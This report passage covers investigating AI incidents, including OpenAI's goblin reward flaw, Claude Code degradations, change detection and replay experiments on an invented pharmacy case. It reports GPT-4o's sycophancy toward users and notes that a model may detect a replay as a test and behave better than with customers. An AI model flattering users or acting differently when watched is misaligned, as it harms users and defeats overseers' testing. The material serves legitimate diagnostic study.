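- All other responses: 33.3 ÷ 97.5 = 0.342 times the average
- Ratio: 26.7 ÷ 0.342 ≈ 78

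So a Nerdy response was about 78 times as likely to mention a goblin as a non-Nerdy response, assuming no response mentioned goblins more than once. If Nerdy responses tended to repeat the word, the ratio is lower.

On the same figures, the Nerdy setting can't explain all the goblin mentions. If Nerdy responses had mentioned goblins at the ordinary rate, the total would still have been 33.3 ÷ 0.975 = 34.2% of what it was.

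The setting's system prompt asked for playful language, and OpenAI accepts that the prompt was part of the explanation for the 78-fold gap. But people who pick a nerdy personality may also ask more questions about fantasy games, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the prompt was to blame.

OpenAI then compared outputs that the model had produced during training and that contained the creature words with others written for the same task, so users' interests could not explain a difference. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. As training went on, mentions of goblins became more common with the Nerdy prompt, and they increased by nearly the same proportion without it, even though the company had given the reward only when the prompt was present.

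OpenAI also describes a loop that could spread the behavior further. Rewarded outputs mentioned creatures, some of the model's outputs became examples for later training, and the next model learned from those examples. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples turned up many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also turned up frogs, but most of those mentions were legitimate.

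Mentions of goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. They rose again in GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy setting but had started training before OpenAI found the faulty reward. The earlier drop alone could have led an investigator to conclude that the setting was the cause. For its coding tool Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces, forbidding talk of the listed creatures unless they were clearly relevant. If mentions had fallen after that instruction, it would have looked as though OpenAI had fixed a problem with the prompt, even though the model's weights were unchanged.

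The evidence that the reward was the cause is good but circumstantial. Two rates that rise together during training could share some other cause, and OpenAI does not report retraining the same model without that reward, which would be the most direct test. The return of the goblins in GPT-5.5 makes OpenAI's account more convincing, because that model's training data contained them but its settings did not.

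### Three changes that looked like one decline

In the goblin inquiry one cause showed up in several places. Anthropic's review of Claude Code, published on April 23, 2026, concerns several causes that looked like one. Anthropic gives these dates for the three product changes:

| Change | Began | Undone | Models | Who met it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users who kept the default |
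| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning on every turn | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users who resumed a session after more than an hour |
| Word limit | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Users of any of the three models |

In March, a programmer who worked without long breaks was affected only by the first change. A colleague who returned to an open session after lunch was affected by two from March 26 onward. None of the three changes was live between April 10 and April 16, so a complaint about a problem on April 12 needs another explanation, such as bad luck or a fault nobody has found. Together, these experiences looked like a broad, inconsistent decline that lasted about seven weeks, so it was natural to say that the model had gotten worse.

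The quickest way to test that summary was to compare products. Integrators who reached the same models through Anthropic's API were unaffected, which rules out the weights and the serving stack. Finer comparisons would separate the three changes from one another. Users who had set the effort level themselves should not have been affected by the first change. New sessions should have been better than resumed ones while the bug was live. When the word limit arrived together with Opus 4.7 on April 16, people still using Opus 4.6 were the most useful group to check, because they had the new prompt and the old weights.

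A complaint that seems unrelated to a fault can also help show when the fault began. Some users complained of reaching their usage limits too soon. Anthropic believes the reasoning bug caused this by repeatedly invalidating the cache, which stores processed text so that follow-up requests take less computation. An investigator can count cache misses per hour, which is much easier than measuring forgetfulness.

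Anthropic began looking into the complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. Many employees were using different builds from the public one, and two unrelated internal experiments made the reasoning bug harder to see. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the bug's cause. So when a supplier says it cannot reproduce a fault, the pharmacy should ask which build, settings and kind of session it tried.

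Both cases concern quality rather than serious harm, which made them easier to investigate. OpenAI could count a single word across all of ChatGPT's traffic, but the pharmacy has only one customer in hospital, which is too few to compute a rate. The pharmacy has to count near misses instead, such as answers that lacked a warning but led to no injury, and hope that they have the same cause as the injury.

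### GPT-4o and the memory upgrade

A case in which people did report serious harm is much less clear. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the update made it sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company knew something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the earlier version that took about 24 hours.

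Those last two steps could mislead anyone reading the timeline later. Any improvement users noticed on Monday morning came from the new prompt, while the faulty weights were still running. The date of the improvement would suggest that the prompt had caused the trouble, when the fault was in the weights.

OpenAI's explanation changed as it learned more. It said in its short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its later account describes several training changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Testing changes one at a time is a poor way to find this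 kind of interaction.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its standard behavior evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide the launch measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the model, as one would expect if it flattered them. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable figures and released it.

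Clean test results from the developer are evidence only about what the tests measured, so the pharmacy should ask whether any of them checked for missing warnings about medicines.

The effect of memory is harder to separate from that of the update by timing, because OpenAI had upgraded ChatGPT's memory only two weeks earlier, on April 10. The upgrade let ChatGPT draw on a user's entire chat history. Futurism reports that many people who went through delusional episodes linked to chatbots, or whose relatives did, name this upgrade as a key factor. One man, whose wife had come to believe in a spiritual world generated by ChatGPT, described a call with another husband in the same situation. When he mentioned the date of the memory upgrade, the other husband replied that it "aligns perfectly".

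That is weak evidence about the cause. The first man supplied the date before the other had given his own, and the two had found each other because their stories were alike. An obsession with a chatbot also has no clear first day, and someone who remembers things going wrong "in April" could mean either change. Futurism notes that people have also pointed to the late-April update. The lawsuits don't separate the two changes either. One family's complaint against OpenAI over a man's suicide alleges that memory, sycophancy and humanlike behavior together made GPT-4o more dangerous.

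Exact dates would help a little. From April 10 to April 24, users had the new memory without the new weights. For about four days they had both, and afterwards they had the new memory with the earlier weights. If a chat log clearly turns delusional on April 14, the late-April update did not start that episode, though it could have made it worse. If the log turns delusional on April 26, the memory, the weights or both could have started it. Because the update included training changes meant to make better use of memory, even exact dates could not fully separate the effects of memory and weights.

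The useful comparison would be between users who had memory on and users who had it off, before and after each date, but only OpenAI has the data. The company wrote that memory worsens sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory broadly increases it. Willison (2025), a programmer already suspicious of the memory feature, reasonably took this to mean that memory may have been part of the problem but was not definitively its cause. OpenAI did not describe the comparison behind its statement, and an average over hundreds of millions of users could easily hide a large effect on the few hundred whom an investigator of serious harm cares about.

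### Testing from outside whether the model changed

The developers in these cases eventually published what they had changed. The pharmacy may not get such an account, and the model's name in its code may have stayed the same. It can still test whether the model's behavior changed by sending the same inputs at different times and comparing the answers. Because answers vary by chance, it has to collect many answers each time and check whether the batches differ by more than chance would explain.

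Comparing whole answers takes a lot of text and so costs a lot. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used the probabilities behind the answers instead. Some APIs return, along with each word or word fragment, the model's probabilities for the likeliest candidates. The test sends the single letter "x", asks for one word fragment back, and records the logarithms of those probabilities. Even an unchanged model gives slightly different numbers each time, because other users' requests and different machines affect the calculation. The test therefore averages the numbers for each candidate over a batch of requests and measures how far the averages have moved since an earlier batch:

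S = average over candidates of | mean before − mean after |

To judge whether S is large, a program pools the two batches, splits them at random many times and computes S for each split. If very few of these splits give an S as large as the original batches did, the model has probably changed.

The investigator chooses the false-alarm rate. If "very few" means fewer than 5%, an unchanged model will trigger a false alarm in one test out of 20. That rate is tolerable for a single comparison but too high for a monitor that runs every hour, which would raise about 438 false alarms in 8,760 tests a year. Chauvin and colleagues used a far stricter rule to monitor 189 real endpoints, which are addresses where a company serves a particular model. They reported a change only when S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms.

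They flagged 37 suspected changes in just over four months. Nobody knows how many were real, because there was no list of true changes to check against. They describe contacting four companies, of which two did not answer and two declined to give details, although one of those two said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 was probably a superficial change in how the system labelled its word fragments.

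The method also needs those probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints that answered on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model access, supplied them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the output words. It looks for prompts at which the model is almost exactly undecided between two first words. At the lowest temperature a model normally gives the same first word every time, but at these prompts it varies between the two, and even a tiny change in the weights can make it settle on one of them. To find such prompts, the program sends random short inputs three times each and keeps those that produce different outputs. It found at least one such prompt for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

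The false-alarm rate can be worked out exactly for the simplest version, which reports a change whenever a word appears in one batch and not in the other. If *k* words are tied and the two batches contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ answers, Chauvin and colleagues prove that

false-alarm rate ≤ *k*(1 − 1/*k*)^*n*₁ + *k*(1 − 1/*k*)^*n*₂

With two tied words, 50 reference answers and three new ones, the first term is almost zero and the second is 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%, the chance that a fair coin lands the same way three times in a row. With ten new answers, the second term falls to 0.2%. Testing five prompts with three new answers each, and raising the alarm if any prompt shows a mismatch, would give a false alarm in about 76% of tests. The 2026 method avoids this by averaging the differences over the five prompts and setting a threshold on the average.

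The papers score each method by the chance that it ranks a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so guessing scores 0.5. The costs are for a year of hourly checks at the prices of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model.

| Method | Study | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the first word | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions with multiple-choice answers | Same | 0.878 | $332 |
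| Statistical comparison of longer answers | Same | 0.670 | $146 |
| Prompts with tied first words | Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Comparison of longer answers at the lowest temperature | Same | 0.88 | $67 |

(The two papers used different sets of models and of deliberate changes, so the scores are only roughly comparable. All the models were small, with at most 9 billion weights.)

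In the field, the 2026 method checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, confirmed one of them. On January 29, the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

The 2025 monitoring found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, and the 2026 monitoring found about 2.4. At those rates, a given nine-day window would contain a suspected change by chance about 2% to 6% of the time. If a monitor had flagged the pharmacy's endpoint nine days before Ruth's conversation, the match would deserve attention but would still be far from proof. The rate varies widely between providers, and the pharmacy's own prompts and software probably change much more often than the model.

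Both methods need a baseline from before the incident. A pharmacy that starts monitoring after Ruth is in hospital can detect only later changes, unless the developer still offers the old version for comparison. If the model's weights are public, testers can instead compare the API with a reference copy they run themselves. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) does this with few queries and makes them look like ordinary traffic, because a provider that recognised a test could answer it with the right model while giving other users a cheaper one.

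A positive result from any of these tests shows only that outputs changed. The methods can detect a single step of extra training, which may have no effect on medical advice. They also cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware.

### Telling serving faults from new weights

Anthropic's September 2025 account describes three faults in the serving stack that users experienced as a worse model. Two were the misconfiguration that produced foreign characters and the compiler bug, both described earlier. The third was a routing error that sent requests to servers set up for much longer inputs.

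Comparing platforms distinguishes these faults from new weights better than any date does. If a model's weights change, its behavior should shift wherever a company serves that version. The routing error affected platforms very unevenly. According to Anthropic, it reached 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour on the company's own service, at most 0.18% on Amazon's, and less than 0.0004% on Google's. The foreign characters did not appear on outside platforms.

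The misconfiguration began affecting Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on the same day, August 25. A shared server configuration is a more likely cause of such a pattern than faults in the models themselves, because separately trained models rarely go wrong on the same day.

Repeating the same request also helps, because new weights shift the probabilities of every answer, while a serving fault often ruins only some requests. But routing at Anthropic was "sticky", so a user who had once reached a wrong server was likely to reach it again. About 30% of Claude Code users active in the period had at least one misrouted message, and some had many. To users with many, the fault would look constant, and to an investigator it would look like a problem with the user's memory. An investigator can test for this by sending the user's exact input from a different account or through a different platform.

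The routing error began on August 5, when it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, but complaints did not surge until August 29, after a change in load balancing sent more requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic did not immediately connect the surge with that change because it looked routine. An investigator who searched only for something new on August 29 would have found the load-balancing change but missed the routing error, and a search only for new models would have found neither.

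Public status pages help outsiders build a timeline if they read the dates correctly. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's status log for these faults, gives the date when engineers recognised a problem, which users may have encountered much earlier. Anthropic added the older model Opus 3 to the log's list of affected models on September 12, more than two weeks after deploying the faulty code.

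These comparisons cannot settle every case. A developer that tries new weights on 5% of users produces the same scattered pattern as a faulty server. Some hosts also save money by serving a copy of a model with rounded weights, without announcing it, and whether that counts as a model change or a serving change is mostly a matter of definition. The difference matters to the pharmacy because it determines whom to ask, and whether to request a list of training changes or the routing and software logs for one minute of one day. If the developer can provide both versions, a controlled replay can compare them on Ruth's input.

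### From a changed model back to its training data

If the developer confirms that the new weights are at fault, it will want to know which part of the training produced the behavior, and nobody outside the company can find that out. The goblins were unusually easy for OpenAI to trace because a program can search training data for a word. A tendency to ask fewer follow-up questions about heart tablets is harder to trace, because no single word identifies it and thousands of examples may each have contributed a little.

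Training-data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output. Researchers can check an estimate by removing the examples it ranks highest, retraining the model and seeing whether the output becomes less likely. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, tried this on a problem close to Ruth's. He fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on 13,698 examples, half of them bad medical advice and half ordinary chat. On questions unrelated to medicine, 28.5% of the model's coherent answers were then harmful, compared with under 1% before the fine-tuning.

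Epifano scored every training example with several attribution methods. He then deleted groups of 685 examples, retrained the model without each group, and measured how much less likely 71 of its harmful answers had become. A good method should predict which deletions reduce that likelihood most. The best method's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured effects on the ten groups he used to choose it, but did no better than random numbers on 20 new groups, with a correlation of −0.05, when he fixed every choice in advance.

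The early success was probably an artefact of the development groups, because he had built six of them from a similar preliminary ranking. The later failure is harder to interpret because the target was noisy. When Epifano retrained five of the groups with a different random seed, the agreement between the two sets of measurements (the intraclass correlation) was only 0.58, where 1 is a perfect match. Roughly, over 40% of the variation came from the randomness of training rather than from which examples he had removed. With a target this noisy, even a perfect method would be expected to reach a correlation of only about √0.58 ≈ 0.76, and five groups are too few to estimate that figure precisely.

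The groups were also too similar, because each was a random sample and so contained about the same amount of bad advice. Even the true labels, which mark exactly which examples were bad, correlated with the measured effects at only 0.04 on the fresh groups. The sample of harmful behavior was also narrow, since 67 of the 71 harmful answers responded to a single question about gender roles. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that attribution fails in general, but it does give a good reason to distrust a developer who identifies the responsible examples from one ranking, without a test on fresh groups and at least one repeat with another seed.

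The method needed modest computing for a small model, with about 12 hours on one high-end processor for the scores and 20 further training runs for the check. For a large commercial model, 20 extra training runs may be infeasible. Asking another language model to read the examples and pick out harmful ones cost a few dollars and worked better here. Of the 685 examples it rated worst, 684 were bad advice, while the attribution method's top 685 included 159 harmless ones. But a language model's review works only when the examples look harmful, and a reward that slightly favours short, confident answers leaves no such examples to find.

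Even correctly identified examples may fail the but-for test. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad advice, the rate of harmful answers fell from 28.5% to 26.8%, a change too small to distinguish from chance, and deleting half brought it to 26.3%. The remaining examples were enough to teach the same behavior, so no single batch was necessary, although the bad advice as a whole clearly caused it. Replacing a quarter of the bad advice with correct answers to the same questions worked better, lowering the rate to 19.5%. So even if a developer reports that it found and deleted the bad data, the pharmacy still needs to see how the retrained model answers a customer like Ruth.

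## Replaying the incident with one component changed at a time

To learn how a version of the system answers a customer like Ruth, the pharmacy has to run her conversation many times and count the bad answers. In a replay experiment, the investigator first reproduces the harm under the recorded conditions and measures how often it happens. The investigator then changes one component at a time, measures again, and finally tests combinations of changes. If the rate drops when only the memory is changed, the memory contributed to the harm.

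### Setting up the replay

The replays need a copy of the system that cannot reach real customers. Orders go to a dummy basket, and the memory returns to its saved state before each run, because a note saved during one replay could otherwise affect the next. Nobody takes the tablets in a replay, so the pharmacy also has to decide in advance what counts as harm. Here, an answer is harmful if it approves ibuprofen without either warning about blood thinners or asking what the heart tablets are. *Causal Agent Replay* recommends fixed scoring rules over a language model's judgement, because that judgement adds noise of its own. If no rule can score an answer, a pharmacist can mark it without knowing which condition produced it.

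The first batch of replays changes nothing. It gives a baseline rate of harmful answers and tests whether the copy behaves like the original system. If 200 unedited replays produce no harmful answer, either the harm was rare or the copy lacks something that was present on the day. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want investigators to compare unedited replays with the original run and report how often they match. Comparing the replays only with one another is not enough, because when they restored the same snapshot five times under one seed, the five runs always agreed with one another, even when all five differed from the original.

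When a model runs on another company's servers, a word-for-word match is usually impossible even at temperature 0, because other users' requests slightly affect the calculation. *Causal Agent Replay* adds that some current models don't accept a temperature setting. In any case, the pharmacy should use the settings from the day of the conversation, since those were in place when customers used the model. It then compares how often harm occurs and ignores differences in wording.

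Next, the investigator swaps one component and keeps everything else the same. It helps to run the conditions in shuffled order over the same days, so that an unannounced change in the serving stack affects them all alike. Removing a long prompt also shortens the input, which could alter the answer by itself. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's list of controls includes a placebo, which replaces the suspect text with harmless text of the same length.

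Changing Ruth's memory also changes what the interaction checker receives. An investigator who reuses the checker's recorded reply, "no interactions found," measures only the direct effect of the memory's words on the model. Rerunning the checker on a copy of its database from that day measures the total effect, which is what mattered to Ruth.

The starting point of the replay matters for the same reason. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn against pairing a corrected history with a world that the error has already changed, such as a corrected memory with a basket that already holds the ibuprofen. The replay has to start before the error to measure the total effect. The inherited damage can be large. In ChainSWE, a benchmark they cite, coding agents fixed 58.9% of a series of bugs when each repair started from correct code, and 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier work.

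### How many replays are enough

One harmful answer in one run is compatible with almost any underlying rate. Suppose the pharmacy wants to distinguish a condition that produces harm 2% of the time from one that produces it 10% of the time. It accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (the power). The number of replays needed in each condition is roughly

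*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for that significance level and that power. With *p*₁ = 0.02 and *p*₂ = 0.10,

*n* ≈ 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.09) / 0.0064 ≈ 134

A slightly more exact version of the formula gives 138, so it is sensible to plan for about 140 replays per condition. Rare harms need far more. Distinguishing a 0.1% rate of harm from a 0.5% rate takes about 2,900 replays per condition, even though the second rate is still five times the first.

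Seeing no harm in 200 independent replays shows, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate of harm is below about 1.5%. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no harm in 200 replays is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is about 1.5%. Dividing three by the number of runs gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. If 20,000 customers a year ask the pharmacy a question like Ruth's, nearly 300 of them would still get a dangerous answer at a rate just under 1.5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without harm.

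### Eight conditions for Ruth's conversation

All the figures in this example are invented. The pharmacy tests three components, each in two states:

- M is the new model version, and its alternative is the old version.
- E is Ruth's memory as it stood, and its alternative is an empty memory.
- P is the pharmacy's system prompt as deployed, and its alternative is a plain prompt that says only that the assistant works for a pharmacy.

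Two states for each of three components make eight conditions, and the pharmacy runs 200 replays in each.

| Condition | Model | Memory | Prompt | Harmful answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Old | Empty | Plain | 0 | 0% |
| M | New | Empty | Plain | 2 | 1% |
| P | Old | Empty | As deployed | 2 | 1% |
| E | Old | As it stood | Plain | 4 | 2% |
| MP | New | Empty | As deployed | 6 | 3% |
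| PE | Old | As it stood | As deployed | 8 | 4% |
| ME | New | As it stood | Plain | 12 | 6% |
| MEP | New | As it stood | As deployed | 60 | 30% |

An investigator who added each component alone to the harmless condition would find harmful behavior at rates of 1%, 1% and 2%, and might conclude that none of the three was responsible. Removing one component at a time from the full case would suggest that each was responsible for most of the harmful behavior. Removing M lowers the rate from 30% to 4%, a drop of 26 points, while removing E lowers it by 27 points and removing P by 24. These drops add up to 77 points, although the full case's rate is only 30%.

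The savings overlap because most of the harm needs all three components. The single effects add up to 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points. Beyond their members' single effects, the pairs add 3 points for ME, 1 for MP and 1 for PE, which brings the total to 9. The remaining 21 points, or 70% of the harm, appear only when the new model, the old memory and the deployed prompt are combined. Testing single components or pairs against the harmless condition would not have revealed this three-way interaction.

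Each of the three is a cause by the looser but-for test, because the harm becomes much less likely without it. Removing components one at a time would have been enough to show this here. If the memory and the prompt had each been enough to cause the harm alone, the investigator would have had to remove both at once to see an effect.

The full case produced 60 harmful answers in 200, so its true rate is probably between 24% and 37%, far above the rate in any other row. The first four rows, with zero to four harmful answers each, could all have the same true rate. The pharmacy can therefore rely on the large joint effect, but not on the difference between 1% and 2%.

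Liu (2026) ran an experiment of this design in *More Is Not Always Better*, though it measured how well an agent answered questions, not whether it caused harm. Liu switched five parts of the agent on and off in all 32 combinations: tool use, memory, planning, step-by-step reasoning and reflection (an instruction to evaluate its own work after each step). With a small model of 8 billion weights, adding reflection to tool use lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.212. With a related model of 70 billion weights, the same addition raised it from 0.369 to 0.441. A component that helps one model can therefore hurt another, which is one way a model update can cause trouble in a product whose prompts and code haven't changed.

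The large model's figures come from a single run, so they may change if the run is repeated. The small model with tools alone scored 0.284 on its first run but averaged 0.233 over ten runs. The most striking result in a table will probably be less striking when repeated, so an investigator should test that condition again with fresh replays before reporting it.

Interactions may also matter less in ordinary use than in Ruth's case. When Liu predicted the small model's 32 scores by adding up the separate effects of the five parts, the sum explained 91.6% of the variation, and adding terms for pairs made predictions for unseen combinations worse. But investigators examine systems in which something has gone wrong, so they are more likely to find a rare combination than they would be in a random sample of products.

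Every extra component doubles the number of conditions. Testing all combinations of eight components would take 256 conditions, or 51,200 replays at 200 per condition. At ten cents per replay, that would cost $5,120, compared with $160 for Ruth's three-component test. A cheaper plan is to run the full case, the harmless case and each removal first, then test all combinations of the few components that seem to matter. It can miss components that substitute for each other, so the pharmacy should also test a few conditions with two components removed at once.

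### Dividing a joint effect

Investigators can measure how much each component contributed with the Shapley value, a method from game theory. They add the three components one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and average the change in the rate that each component causes. In the first row below, adding the new model raises the rate from 0% to 1%, adding the memory then raises it to 6%, and adding the prompt raises it to 30%.

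| Order of adding | M adds | E adds | P adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, E, P | 1 | 5 | 24 |
| M, P, E | 1 | 27 | 2 |
| E, M, P | 4 | 2 | 24 |
| E, P, M | 26 | 2 | 2 |
| P, M, E | 2 | 27 | 1 |
| P, E, M | 26 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 10 | 11 | 9 |

The shares are 10 points for the model, 11 for the memory and 9 for the prompt, which add up to 30. Dividing each joint effect equally among the components that produce it gives the same shares. The model gets its own 1 point, half of the 3 points it shares with the memory, half of the 1 point it shares with the prompt, and a third of the 21 points that need all three, so its share is 1 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 7 = 10 points.

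*Who's the MVP?* (2025) used Shapley values to divide credit among the planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules of AI agents, and Liu computed them for his five components. He found that tool use added 0.177 to the score on average and that planning subtracted 0.029. A component can also have a negative share of the harm in an incident, as an output filter would if it caught some of the dangerous answers.

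The number of orders grows very fast, so for longer lists *Causal Agent Replay* averages over a random sample of orders. The paper tests this on an artificial three-step process in which the bad outcome occurs only if two particular steps go wrong. The method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to those two steps and about zero to the third, and the total of 0.909 was almost exactly the true value of 0.91. Adding up single-step effects on the same process gave more than the total, as the 77 points did for the pharmacy. The paper tests only artificial processes with known answers, so the results show that the arithmetic works but not how well the method works on a real deployment.

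Going back to the old model would lower the rate by 26 points, as the table of conditions shows, even though the model's share is only 10 points. The table is therefore the better guide for choosing a repair. The shares also don't support a ranking of the components here. With 200 replays per condition, the 2-point gap between memory and prompt has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so it could easily be chance.

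The shares also depend on how the investigator divides up the system, even when the replay results stay the same. Suppose the developer argues that the pharmacy's memory software and prompt should count as one component because one company runs both, and the pharmacy agrees. There are now two components and two possible orders. The model adds 1 point when it comes first and 26 when it comes second, so its share, the average of the two, rises to 13.5, and the pharmacy's combined share falls from 20 to 16.5.

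The calculation also leaves out the order in which the changes actually happened. The prompt and the note were in place long before the new version arrived, so in that order the model added 26 points. The pharmacy could point to that figure. The developer could reply that the pharmacy had built a product whose safety depended on the old version's behavior. A Shapley value averages over both accounts and cannot show which is right. It also contains nothing about who knew of the danger, who had promised to test for it or whose job it was to keep the medicine list current. Those facts determine blame, and they come from contracts, emails and professional rules.

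### A new ability or an old one brought out

The developer will also want to know whether the update gave the model a new ability to do this harm or made an existing ability appear more often. A capability is newly acquired if the old version could not show it with any input, and newly elicited if the old version already had it and a new prompt, memory, tool or tendency now brings it out.

In the invented example, row PE combines the old model with Ruth's memory and the pharmacy's prompt. The old model gave a harmful answer in 8 of 200 runs in this setup, or 4%. The update therefore raised the rate from 4% to 30% but did not create the ability to give harmful answers. A single confirmed harmful answer from the old model, with the same memory and prompt, would have been enough to show that the ability predated the update, but not to measure the increase.

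It is much harder to show that the old version couldn't produce the harmful answer. If it had given no harmful answer in 200 runs, its true rate could still have been just under 1.5%, and a different wording might have brought the answer out. A model can also hold information that its answers don't show. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) examined the internal activations of models reading the logs of failed agents. The activations contained enough information to identify the responsible step, but the models failed to name it. Before concluding that an old version lacked an ability, an investigator should try hard to bring it out with varied prompts and many samples.

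The old model could clearly give bad advice about painkillers. Whether the old model was capable of the harm matters more when the harm takes skill, as when an agent finds a way around its permissions. Returning to the old version removes the problem if that version lacks the skill. Otherwise, it only makes the harm less frequent. In the pharmacy's case, the old model's 4% rate would still mean a dangerous answer in one of every 25 conversations like Ruth's.

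### When the replay no longer matches the incident

Half of the eight conditions use the old model. If the developer has retired it, the pharmacy can't run those four and can no longer tell whether the update mattered. It can still learn a good deal about its own components from the other four. With the new model, the rate is 1% with neither the memory nor the deployed prompt, 6% with only the memory, 3% with only the prompt and 30% with both. Another old model might be a rough substitute, but a comparison with it wouldn't settle whether this update mattered, which is what the developer and the pharmacy are arguing about.

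Outside sources change as well. If the assistant had read a web page about painkillers and the publisher has since corrected it, fetching the page again would make every condition look safer. The usual remedy is to save each page and tool reply and serve the saved copies during the replay. But if a changed component leads the agent to send a different query, there is no saved reply to serve. The investigator then has to stop the run, count it as incomplete or obtain the source as it was at the time of the incident. Tools with real effects, such as payments, are harder still to replay, and *Causal Agent Replay* leaves them out and uses only imitation tools.

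In a long session, the replay may never reach the situation the investigator wants to study, because an agent that takes 80 steps can depart from the recorded path at step 3. Starting from a state saved just before the suspect step avoids this. To find that step, *Causal Agent Replay* keeps the recorded actions up to a given point, lets the model decide again from there, and counts the outcomes. A new decision at an early step also leads to new decisions at every later step, so an early step that didn't cause the failure can seem important. The paper therefore picks the last step where a new decision still clearly changes the outcome, since after that point the agent was committed to the failure.

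AI systems often replace long histories with summaries, which can introduce errors. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a study of 590 such replacements. The researchers continued each run from the new summary and from a fuller history, three to five times each. They rebuilt each starting state by repeating the recorded actions but did not measure whether it matched the original. If it didn't, the comparison may still be fair as long as both sets of runs started from the same rebuilt state, but the result may not apply to the original run.

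A model may also detect that a replay is a test and answer more carefully than it would with a customer. An account named "test_user_2", a tool that returns "mock reply" or a date that clashes with the conversation could reveal the test. If the new version detects tests better than the old one, it will behave better in the replays than with customers, and the update will look safer than it is.

The best check is to compare replays with real use. In the invented figures from the pharmacist's review, 12% of answers to customers with an old note lacked a warning after the switch. The pharmacy can replay a random sample of those same conversations without changing anything. If only 2% of the replayed answers lack a warning, the replay differs from the shop in some way that matters, and recognition of the test is one possible reason. (The 30% in the table of conditions can't serve for this check,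 because it concerns Ruth's conversation alone.)

The result of even a faithful replay depends on the comparison the investigator chooses. The example compares Ruth's stored memory with an empty one, which shows whether the assistant did worse than it would have with no information about her. Comparing it with a memory that correctly listed warfarin would show how much harm an up-to-date record could have prevented. That might be more than an empty memory would have prevented, because the interaction checker would have received the right list. Removing entries one at a time, which the example does not do, would show which one caused the harm.

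The plain prompt is also a debatable baseline. The deployed prompt may contain a protective line, such as an instruction to ask about other medicines, alongside the one about reassurance. Replacing the whole prompt would then remove both, and the measured effect would be the harm caused by one line minus the harm prevented by the other. Taking out one line at a time, as Anthropic's engineers did with Claude Code's prompt, would separate the two effects. A report should state what replaced each component, because readers can't interpret "the prompt added 24 points" without knowing what the pharmacy used instead.

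### How replay has performed on failed agents

Published research on replay mostly concerns agents that got a benchmark question wrong. Its methods are similar to those an incident investigator would use, but its standards for calling something a cause are often looser.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, go through a failed run from the beginning. At each step, an analysing program proposes a corrected action and the system continues from there. They count the first step where the correction turns failure into success as the decisive error. Using this procedure and planting errors in successful runs, they labelled more than 2,000 runs and trained a small model on them to analyse logs. On the Who&When benchmark, that model scored up to 18 percentage points higher than much larger commercial models.

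The labels may not be fully reliable, because the analysing program can see the correct solution. A strong enough hint can make a run succeed even when it is given at a step where the agent had done nothing wrong. In Ruth's case, a correction that mentioned warfarin would prevent the harm at almost any step, including the first.

In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) test a suspected cause from the log by editing the instruction or plan at that step and rerunning the agent three times. They count the suspicion as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agent carried out the edit in at least two runs and still made little progress. In 234 edited attempts at web-research tasks, they validated 49 suspicions, partly validated 16, refuted 46 and could not decide on 123. In one undecided case, the edit was an instruction to jump to the bottom of a web page,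 but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one screen. After the researchers added such a tool and improved how the agent read PDF files, edits of the same kind solved three previously undecided cases.

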